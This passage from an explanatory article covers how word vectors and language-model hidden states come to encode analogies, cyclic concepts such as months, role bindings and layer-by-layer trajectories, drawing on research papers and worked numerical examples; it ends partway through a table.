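"Cat" and "dog" both occur near "vet", "fur" and "feed", but "parliament" rarely does. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one fixed vector per word, relies on this idea. During training, it aligns the vectors of words that often occur close together and pushes those of unrelated words apart, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry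 of model representations* (2026). Because "cat" and "dog" share many neighbouring words, their vectors end up close together.

This explains why similar words are close together, but not why the offset from "queen" to "king" resembles the one from "woman" to "man". For that we need a measure of how strongly two words are associated, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

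Here p(c | w) is the probability that a word near w is c. The PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if more often.

Suppose that training makes the dot product of each word vector w with each context vector c approximately equal to their PMI. When we subtract the equation for "queen" from the one for "king", p(c) cancels:

(king − queen) · c ≈ log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)].

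The table gives invented probabilities for three context words.

| Context word | Near "king" | Near "queen" | Near "man" | Near "woman" | Log of either ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 1.39 |
| she | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.048 | −1.39 |
| throne | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

"Throne" is 80 times as likely near "king" as near "man", but it is equally likely near "king" and "queen", and equally likely near "man" and "woman". In every row, the ratio for "king" and "queen" equals the ratio for "man" and "woman". The offset from "queen" to "king" therefore has the same dot product with every context vector as the offset from "woman" to "man". If the context vectors span the space, only one vector has all these dot products, so the two offsets are equal.

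### Where the derivation is only approximate

Real ratios do not match in every context. For instance, "bee" often appears near "queen" in text, but not near "woman". The offsets are therefore only roughly parallel, which helps explain why analogy tests succeed for some relations and fail for others.

Word2vec also does not reproduce the PMI exactly. Karkada and colleagues model it as approximating a similar quantity, 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = p(w, c)/(p(w) p(c)) and the PMI is log r. The two are close for r = 2, at 0.67 and 0.69, but for r = 10 they are 1.64 and 2.30. For two words that never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity while the other quantity is −2. The offsets between words change too. Suppose that, with the same context word, r is 2 for "king" and 0.5 for "queen", and 8 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Both ratios are 4 to 1, so the difference in PMI is the same for each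 pair, but the difference in the other quantity is 1.33 for the first pair and 0.89 for the second.

Finally, the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every entry. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million word pairs, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns among them. This limit helps in the case of the months, as explained below.

### From word vectors to next-token prediction

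A language model also scores words with dot products, but it takes them between each word's output vector and a hidden state that depends on the whole text so far. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* proposes a simplified theory of this case. It assumes that every text reflects a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of them and leaves the rest open, and each complete combination corresponds to one next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word can be "king" or "queen".

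The first theorem is similar to the PMI argument. Suppose the odds of female to male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts. Then for each such context with hidden state h, h · (queen − king) and h · (woman − man) both equal the log of these odds, so the two offsets have the same projection onto the subspace that these hidden states span. The condition holds if all concepts are independent, but real text often violates it. For example, a text about a monastery makes male words more likely without settling the gender of the next person.

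The second part of the theory covers contexts that determine the concept's value, and it does not require equal odds. After such a context, the wrong gender should have zero probability. Softmax can approach zero only if the difference between the scores keeps growing, so gradient descent keeps adding to the offsets in the same direction.

For example, let the hidden state be (1, 0) when the context specifies female and (−1, 0) when it specifies male. Suppose the offsets for two word pairs start in opposite directions, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Only the first coordinate helps separate the two contexts, so gradient descent changes only that one. The cosine between the offsets is 0.92 when they reach (5, 1) and (5, −1), and 0.98 when they reach (10, 1) and (10, −1). By the theorem, the cosine approaches 1. Under further conditions on the starting values, the difference between the hidden states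 also comes to point in the same direction.

This covers only the small part of next-token prediction where each context settles a single concept, so the researchers trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The offsets for a concept had average cosines of at least 0.97, even though these data do not generally satisfy the first theorem's condition. Linear structure also remained when the researchers left out some combinations of concepts or used fewer dimensions than concepts.

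In LLaMA-2 7B, they compared the hidden states of sentences and their translations. The difference between French and Spanish sentences, for instance, was closer to the offset between French and Spanish words than to unrelated offsets. But the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Lee and colleagues point out that this theory, like the one behind the causal inner product, covers only the last layer.

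### Why the months form a circle

Unlike a yes-or-no concept, a concept that varies continuously can produce a circle. Karkada and colleagues start from the fact that, in English Wikipedia, how often two months occur together relative to chance depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, are about as strongly associated as June and August. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount barely changes their association.

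Suppose the association between two months that are m months apart is cos(2πm/12). It is 1 for a month with itself, 0 for two months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for two months half a year apart. If we place the months evenly around a circle of radius 1, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their association. The circle therefore reproduces all the associations in two dimensions.

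The real association falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and such a curve is a sum of cosine waves. The slowest wave, with one cycle per year, gives the large circle, and waves with two, three or more cycles add smaller circles in further dimensions. For many evenly spaced words, the radius of the circle for n cycles is proportional to

1 / √(1 + (2πns)²),

where s is the distance, as a fraction of the year, over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. If that distance is three months, s is 0.25, and the second and third circles have 56 and 39 percent of the first one's radius. A two-dimensional plot shows only the first circle.

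Years do not repeat, so by the same argument their representations form an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can read the year from this curve because the coordinates are waves, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Each faster wave improves the estimate.

The researchers compared these predictions with word vectors from Wikipedia and with hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, and the shapes agreed well. The exceptions have identifiable causes. The curve for years in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but not in Gemma, which can use context to tell the meanings apart. Gemma represents 1735 and 1835 as similar because it splits years into single digits.

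The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When the researchers set the association between every pair of months to zero and recomputed the vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The vectors keep only the strongest patterns, and in a vocabulary with thousands of seasonal words, the 144 entries for pairs of months have little influence on those patterns.

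The proofs apply only to word vectors, though the shapes observed in language models match the predicted ones. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple word-pair statistics before more complex ones. If so, it is plausible that later learning builds on these shapes. Their theory does not cover hierarchies such as animal and mammal.

### Distance along the curve

Translation symmetry predicts a shape from word counts. A more general argument by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, doesn't say where the geometry comes from, but it shows how little is needed for a curve to preserve the distances within a concept. They assume that each value of the concept has its own vector of length 1, that the vectors vary continuously, and that for nearby values the cosine falls with the squared distance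 d² in the concept:

cosine ≈ 1 − a d².

If two vectors of length 1 represent values of a concept that are a small distance d apart, and their cosine is about 1 − ad² for some constant a, then the squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine, or about 2ad². The distance between them is therefore about √(2a) × d. A longer stretch of the curve is made up of many such short steps, so its length is proportional to the distance it covers in the concept, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

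In an OpenAI text-embedding model, the dates of the year formed a loop, and distances along it had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. In Mistral 7B, the circle of months also wound through a third dimension, as we would expect from the smaller circles in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

Years in GPT-2 small fit less well. They were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.99 by measuring distance on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after the simpler one failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The uneven spacing also conflicts with exact translation symmetry, under which 1910 and 1911 would be as far apart as 1990 and 1991.

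### How parallel offsets develop during training

Most of these arguments concern the end of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived exact formulas for how the offsets change during training. They use a two-layer linear network and data that vary in two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the cosine between the circle-to-square offset for red shapes and the one for blue shapes.

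We can write the average states of the four classes as m ± s ± c ± i. The vector s represents shape, c represents colour, and i is an interaction, added for red squares and blue circles and subtracted for the other two. The red offset is then 2s + 2i and the blue one is 2s − 2i. If s and i are perpendicular, their cosine is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖i‖² / ‖s‖².

The offsets are parallel only if there is no interaction (ν = 0). Yang and colleagues prove that after unlimited training, the network's ν is the square root of ν in the inputs times ν in the targets, which are the outputs the network should learn. For example, if ν is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.08 in the targets, it ends at 0.2 in the network. The cosine between the offsets is then 0.33 in the inputs, 0.85 in the targets and 0.67 in the network. The network's cosine reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction.

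During training, the cosine can rise above its final value and then fall back. With smaller starting weights, it gets closer to 1 and stays there longer. So a network can seem to have settled on parallel offsets when further training would make them less parallel. Deeper networks reach a higher final cosine if the targets are more consistent than the inputs. The researchers saw the predicted effects of starting weights and depth in small image networks.

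They also proved that two common types of nonlinear function generally make the offsets less parallel. In Gemma 4 E2B, replacing the nonlinear function in the last MLP with one that leaves its input unchanged made the offsets more parallel for all 18 pairs of languages they tested. After this change, probes trained on some words transferred to others about one percentage point better on average. This supports the result about nonlinear functions, but nobody has confirmed that the formulas for the course of training hold in a language model.

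### Frequent and rare relations

If the geometry comes from word statistics, it should be clearer for facts that the training text mentions often. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public.

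For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that Ws + b approximates the final hidden state, where s is the subject's state in a middle layer. They computed W and b from eight examples and used them to edit the states of other subjects. In "Miles Davis plays the", for instance, they changed the state for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The score is the share of edits that produce the intended prediction.

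The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object of a relation appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects alone. Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held both early and late in training, so how often the pairs had appeared together mattered more than how far training had progressed.

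According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that the relation between a country and its capital, which often appear together, was linear in GPT-J and OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues did not find a linear representation for the rarer relation between a company and its chief executive.

The study did not change the training data, so the correlation does not prove that frequency is the cause. The models also recall frequent relations more accurately, and the relations differ in other ways. For example, companies change their chief executives much more often than countries change their capitals. The threshold is also not strict, since some relations became linear at lower counts.

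### Do different models develop the same geometry?

If text statistics are the main cause, models that learn from similar text should develop similar geometry. Comparing two models coordinate by coordinate would not reveal this. If one model has "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), and another has them at (0, 2) and (−1.2, 1.6), the second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. Researchers therefore compare the relationships between concepts within each model.

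Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, did this for 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To study how context moves a concept, they also recorded the state for each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in prompts that asked about its sensory properties, typical situations or other aspects. A word's displacement is the difference between its state in the neutral prompt and its state in one of the other prompts.

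Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The pattern of displacements was similar across models. To predict a word's displacement in one model, the researchers averaged the displacements of other words in that model, weighting each word by how similar its displacement was to the target word's in a second model. The predictions were significantly better than chance.

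To guard against chance similarity, the researchers shuffled the data 200 times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They also report that word co-occurrence alone does not explain the concepts' shared geometry, and that this geometry collapses when they scramble the context.

Models may also converge on a single geometry as they become more capable, but Hu and colleagues' comparison with one strong model does not establish this stronger claim. Among 16 of the models, those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the comparison. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and a statistically insignificant 0.31 with model size. However, five of the 16 models belong to the Qwen family, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the more capable models may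 simply have had better training data.

The similarity measure ignores rotation, so even when two models score high, a steering vector from one may not work in the other unless researchers first find a map between their spaces. Two models can also score above chance and still differ greatly. Gemma's similar states for 1735 and 1835 come from how it splits text into tokens, so a model that splits years differently may not have them. Lee and colleagues also cite a recurrent network that represents a token's position by concentric layers instead of a direction, so architecture may matter as well as text.

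## How do vectors record who did what to whom?

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events. If a hidden state were only the sum of its concepts' vectors, both sentences would give the same point, because order doesn't affect a sum. The same problem arises with 7 − 4 and 4 − 7, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A system has to record which item fills which position, as well as which items are present.

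Symbolic structures avoid the problem by giving each item a slot, such as "subject: dog, verb: bites, object: man". A model could imitate this with a separate direction for every combination, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object". With 50,000 words and ten positions, it would need 500,000 directions. Superposition might let the model fit that many, but it would have to learn each one separately, and nothing it learned about dogs as subjects would carry over to dogs as objects.

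### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which combine reusable vectors for items, called fillers, and slots, called roles. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of each coordinate of f multiplied by each coordinate of r. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

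Let dog be (1, 2), man (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). We can leave out the verb, which would need a third role. For "dog bites man", dog ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and man ⊗ object has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). For "man bites dog", the sum has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences are now different points.

We find the subject of "dog bites man" by unbinding, which means taking the dot product of each row with the subject vector (1, 0). This gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog". Doing the same with the object vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the vector for "man".

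The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If object is (0.6, 0.8), the table for "dog bites man" has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Multiplying the table by the subject vector now gives (2.8, 2.6), a mixture of "dog" and "man". But the vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with subject and 0 with object, so multiplying the table by it gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for "dog". This is called an unbinding vector, and one exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

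The disadvantage is that the tables get large. Combining a filler and a role that have 64 coordinates each produces a table of 4,096 numbers. If the whole sentence then fills a role in a longer one, as in "Alice says that dog bites man", the size multiplies again.

### Keeping the number of dimensions fixed

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods related to tensor products. Many of them bind a filler to a role with an operation whose result has no more coordinates than its inputs. One such operation multiplies matching coordinates. If all coordinates are 1 or −1, multiplying the result by the role again recovers the filler, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1.

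| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |
| man | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| subject | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| object | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |
| dog × subject | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| man × object | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |
| sum of the two products | (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0) |
| sum × subject | (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0) |

The last row should be "dog" but is only similar to it. Its dot product is 4 with "dog" and 0 with "man", so a program that compares it with every known word still picks "dog".

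The error comes from the other pair, which multiplication by "subject" turns into something like a random vector. As more pairs are added, this noise grows in the same way as interference between concepts. In 1,000 dimensions, with dot products divided by 1,000, the right word scores about 1, and the typical noise is 0.09 for 10 pairs and 0.5 for 250. The method therefore becomes unreliable for long lists. Tensor products can similarly use more role vectors than there are role dimensions, but unbinding is then inexact.

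### Do hidden states have this form?

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, claim that neural networks arrive at tensor products by themselves in training. In their formula, the hidden state is

h = W × (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where the sum is written out as one long vector, W is a matrix that resizes and rotates it, and b is a constant. To test this, they trained an encoder of exactly this form to reproduce a network's hidden states from a list of fillers and roles. With small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, they replaced the real hidden state with the encoder's version, and the output was still correct 99.97 percent of the time.

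They also tested Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and gpt-oss-20b on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." Because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, the full stop is the first token whose hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. The formula explained between 64 and 74 percent of the variance in the full stop's hidden state.

Zhang and McCoy then derived four common research methods from the formula. In one, activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and check whether the answer changes.

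| Method | Explanation under the formula | Result when built from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence analogies | Replacing one filler adds the same offset, whatever fills the other roles | As accurate as analogies from real states, or more so |
| Linear probes | The probe reverses W and unbinds one role | 98 to 100 percent correct in Qwen3 8B, close to trained probes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each latent detects one filler in one role | In the three language models, latents were higher for sentences with their pair than for those without it in 95 to 100 percent of comparisons |
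| Activation patching | The copied state differs in one filler | Effects correlated at 0.9998 or more with real patching |

Reversing W is the least secure step. In the recurrent networks, the hidden state usually had 256 numbers and the table had 4,096, so many different tables would give the same state. An approximate inverse still worked, but Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation for why.

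### Shared parts or one vector per pair?

The formula is still a sum, but each term represents a pair, such as "dog as subject", instead of a single concept. A good fit therefore rules out a plain sum of "dog", "bites" and "man", but not a sum of unrelated vectors, one for each pair. Because Zhang and McCoy's filler vectors had at least 128 coordinates and their sentences used only 82 different nouns and verbs, W could assign an arbitrary vector to every pair, and the formula would fit just as well.

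To tell the difference, researchers can fit the formula without certain pairs and then predict them. The fitted parts should predict "dog as subject" if it is built from the same parts as "dog as object" and "man as subject", but not if every pair has its own arbitrary vector. When Zhang and McCoy left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, the formula explained 95 percent of the variance for sentences with the missing pairs, compared with 97 percent for other sentences. They ran this test on models that produce sentence embeddings, not on the three language models.

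McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild a list or sentence from the hidden state of the full stop that followed it. When n pairs in an example were missing from the fit, guessing the places of known words would be right once in n! attempts, or one in six for three pairs. The formula did substantially better. McCoy and Smolensky both worked on the study, so it is not independent confirmation of either theory.

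They also checked whether gpt-oss-20b itself depends on the structure. In six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, they took the part of the prompt that varied and replaced its hidden states at every layer with values from the formula. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list x", and each token's state had to include pairs for earlier tokens as well as its own.

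The researchers also used the formula to edit one part of a prompt's structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the pair for 3 and adding the pair for 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90 percent. Editing a word's own hidden state was usually enough to change that word. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the states of other tokens, so gpt-oss-20b seems to spread information about structure across the prompt.

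### Entities and attributes in a prompt

Grammar supplies roles such as subject and object, but a prompt can state several facts of the same form. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", both names have the same grammatical role, and so do both cities. The model needs some other way to record which person lives in which city.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model assigns each fact an abstract label, called a binding ID. The states for "Alice" and "Paris" both contain ID 0, and those for "Bob" and "Rome" both contain ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute with Bob's ID. When the states of the two attributes swap positions, the pairings stay the same because each state keeps its ID.

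*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) later found that models use more than one kind of label. It studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. There, the models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an entity through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the entity.

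### Facts addressed by order of mention

These studies looked for labels on the stated entities. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, instead examined the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the question. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", he changed the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats and measured how this state moved. His hypothesis is

state = context offset + address of the fact in question + small error.

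The offset varies from prompt to prompt, but the address depends only on whether the fact came first, second, third and so on. If the first address is (0, 1) and the second is (2, 0), then switching from the first fact to the second always moves the state by (2, −1), whatever the names and foods. Zhou calls the average of this change over many prompts the ordinal vector.

He tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With new names, the change had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 with the ordinal vector. When he put Bob's fact before Alice's, the same switch from Alice to Bob moved the state in nearly the opposite direction, with cosines of −0.82 to −0.93, which would not have happened if the direction stood for Bob.

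A name's position among the names usually matches its fact's position among the facts, so Zhou tested cases where the two differ. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of such cases, the state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position. Adding filler text showed that the address does not encode distance in tokens either.

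The main intervention used lists of four facts. Zhou left the question unchanged, added an ordinal vector from other prompts at one middle or late layer, and counted how often the model answered with the intended fact from the new list. Random vectors of the same length almost never led the model to give the intended fact.

| Answers that switched to the intended fact (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
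|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 84 | 54 | 36 |
| Eight facts | 34 | 21 | 7 |
| One fact with two subjects | 65 | 34 | 12 |
| Short paragraphs with varied wording | 45 | 42 | 14 |
| Four facts, using the prompt's own state for the other question | 97 | 96 | 92 |

The last row is an upper limit, and the distance from it shows how much of the relevant state the shared vector misses. In Gemma, the addresses explain only 29 percent of the variation between questions about the same prompt. The method is also weak in longer lists. The first address is far from the others, but later ones lie closer together, and ordinal vectors were less likely to retrieve facts whose addresses had near neighbours. This might explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found retrieval by position unreliable in the middle of a list.

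A further test used facts such as "Alice loves Bob", where a question can ask for either person. The model's state depended on both the fact's place and the role the question asked about, and vectors for changing the role worked in 34 to 65 percent of cases. Adding a vector for the fact to one for the role predicted the states almost as well as giving each combination its own vector. A sum is sufficient here because each question asks about only one fact and one role, which can be paired in only one way.

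The geometry appears to come from training on text. After OLMo 2 7B had trained on 5 billion tokens, the change followed the names in the question. By 42 billion tokens, it followed the order of facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### Symbols in vectors, or an approximation?

McCoy and colleagues argue that such networks implicitly contain symbolic structure. The success with missing pairs supports this view, and so do the edits, which change one part of a structure and leave the rest alone. Zhou's addresses work like the numbers of storage slots, which stay the same whatever the slots contain. The model's real states are noisier than a symbolic record. With complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues' decoders made more mistakes when given the real states than when given states from the formula. McCoy and colleagues see the real states as an imperfect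 version of the same structure.

On the other reading, the models only approximate symbol processing. A program fetches the seventh record in a list as reliably as the first, but reaching a fact by its address became much harder as Zhou's lists grew. The models also use words as well as positions, which suggests several overlapping mechanisms rather than one general rule. The researchers chose the roles themselves, mostly tested sentences built from templates, and described the states but not the steps that produce them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks compute tensor products.

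The kinds of errors a model makes can help show whether it has symbolic structure or only approximates it from familiar examples. Noise alone doesn't rule out symbolic structure, since a computer with faulty memory still processes symbols. If a model has symbolic structure with some noise, its errors should depend on how many pairs a state contains and how close their role vectors are, but not on which words fill the roles. It should then read "man bites dog" as accurately as "dog bites man". If the model approximates the structure from familiar examples, it should misread unusual combinations more often, usually as the familiar ones.

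Researchers could test this by training a model on text in which certain words never appear in certain roles, then comparing its errors on those combinations with its errors on combinations that did appear. The tests with missing pairs do not answer this question, because researchers left the pairs out only when fitting the formula, and the pairs could have appeared many times in the language models' training text.

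## How does the state move through the layers before a word is chosen?

Most of the experiments on directions, curves and binding measure the hidden state at a single layer. A layer trajectory is the path of the hidden state at one token position from the first layer to the last.

Each layer makes one step along this path:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

Suppose the old state is (2, 0, 0), attention adds (0, 0.4, 0) and the MLP adds (0.2, 0.3, 0). The new state is (2.2, 0.7, 0), and its cosine with the old one is 0.95. If the layer's output replaced the old state instead, the new state would be (0.2, 0.7, 0), with a cosine of 0.27. Because each layer adds to the state, the state tends to move in small steps, although a layer can still add a vector longer than the state itself.

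Ning and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that models tolerate swapping or deleting middle layers better than early or late ones. This fits the idea that each middle layer makes a modest change in a shared space. In Ning and colleagues' own plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA, attention outputs and MLP outputs formed clearly separate groups across the middle layers, so the two parts of a layer's update usually point in different directions.

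### Predictions from the middle layers

All layers add to the same vector, so we can apply the unembedding to it after any layer to rank the tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist described this method, called the logit lens, in 2020 (a logit is a token's score).

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the logit lens assumes every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model but less so in earlier layers. For example, suppose the output vectors are Paris (1, 1, 0), Rome (1, −1, 0) and seven (0, 0, 1), and a middle state is (1, −1, 0). The logit lens gives scores of 0, 2 and 0, so "Rome" ranks first. But if the remaining layers always reverse the sign of the second coordinate, the final state is (1, 1, 0) and the model predicts "Paris". The middle state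 already represented Paris, but in different coordinates from those of the final layer. A lens also ranks some token first even when the state contains nothing that corresponds to a word.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that readings from that layer match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a question has an unstated middle step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

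They propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how each coordinate of a final state responds to a small change in each coordinate of the state at layer ℓ:

J = average of ∂(final state at the same or a later position) / ∂(state at layer ℓ).

J is averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the usual effect of a change rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying the state by J before applying the unembedding corrects for the change of coordinates. In the Paris example, J reverses the second coordinate, so the lens outputs "Paris". The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

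The top-ranked token can change several times with depth. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. On the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank about 70 percent of the way through the layers, 42 reached it about eight percent of the total depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. When the researchers copied states between prompts, they found that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

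### The shape of the path

Lenses show which words a state makes likely, but not how far it has moved or how widely the states of different texts spread. One measure of spread is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to tell nearby states apart. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire twists through three dimensions. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Valeriani and colleagues that intrinsic dimension rises and later falls across the layers. The measurement doesn't show the cause, but context could explain the rise because it creates new differences between states, and the later layers may then remove differences that are no longer needed.

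In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Sarfati and colleagues modelled the movement of states by fitting a simple random process to bundles of trajectories. At each step, the process rotates and stretches the whole bundle in the same way, then moves each state by a random amount. The language model always produces the same path for the same text, so the random part stands for differences between texts that the shared rotation and stretching leave out. The process can describe how a bundle moves and spreads, but not why one text ends at "Paris" and another at "Rome".

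In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compared the paths that different kinds of text take through a model's layers. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. For most prompts, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each layer, which gave one path per prompt. A path's length is the sum of the distances between the states at neighbouring layers. Its curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps, so a straight line has a curvature of 0 degrees.

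| Measurement | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn, multi-step reasoning | 45° | 48° | 41° |
| Average turn, small changes of wording | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Growth in distance between two senses of a word | 5.6 times | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |

From about the middle layers onwards, prompts about the same category, such as animals, also moved closer together relative to other prompts. This effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the category labels. In GPT-2, the cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the model, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. The averaged state therefore changed direction least in the middle layers, though the changes there were still not tiny.

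Averaging over tokens can hide movement. If one token's state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and another's from (1, 0) to (1, −2), their average stays at (1, 0), and the measured path length is zero. The average also gives more weight to long vectors, such as the state at the first position in GPT-2 Large. If GPT-2 Small is similar, this state could dominate the average for a prompt with 5 to 15 tokens.

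Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature measures how much computation a task requires. But reasoning prompts also differ in length and content from rewordings such as "cat" and "a cat", and none of the study's controls separates these factors. The results for ambiguous words need particular caution because a figure caption describes a 6.5-fold separation as coming from "mock data". The researchers also acknowledge that they observed the paths but did not test whether changing a path's shape changes the answer.

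### Which movements affect the prediction

Lengths and angles treat all directions alike, although a large movement in one direction may leave the prediction unchanged while a small one in another reverses it. Mudarisov and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the loss-to-go:

loss-to-go(X) = the loss after running the remaining layers on X.

Here X contains the states at one layer for all positions up to the one where the model makes its prediction. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q log(q/p) over the vocabulary, which measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the target probabilities q. If the target is the model's normal prediction, the loss-to-go is zero on the normal path and grows as the state moves away from it.

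For a small movement v, the growth is approximately ½ vᵀKv, where

K = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

This J contains the rates at which the scores change with the hidden state in one text, whereas the J-lens uses an average over many texts. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the scores. Multiplying by J on both sides turns this into a measure of how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the hidden state, so Mudarisov and colleagues call K the pullback Fisher operator. The quantity vᵀKv is the variance of the score changes that v causes, weighting each token by its probability.

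For example, suppose the final state is (2, 1, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.84 for "Paris", 0.11 for "Rome" and 0.04 for "seven". No layers remain, so J is the table of output vectors.

| Movement v | Change in scores (Paris, Rome, seven) | vᵀKv | Multiple of v at which the estimated KL divergence is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
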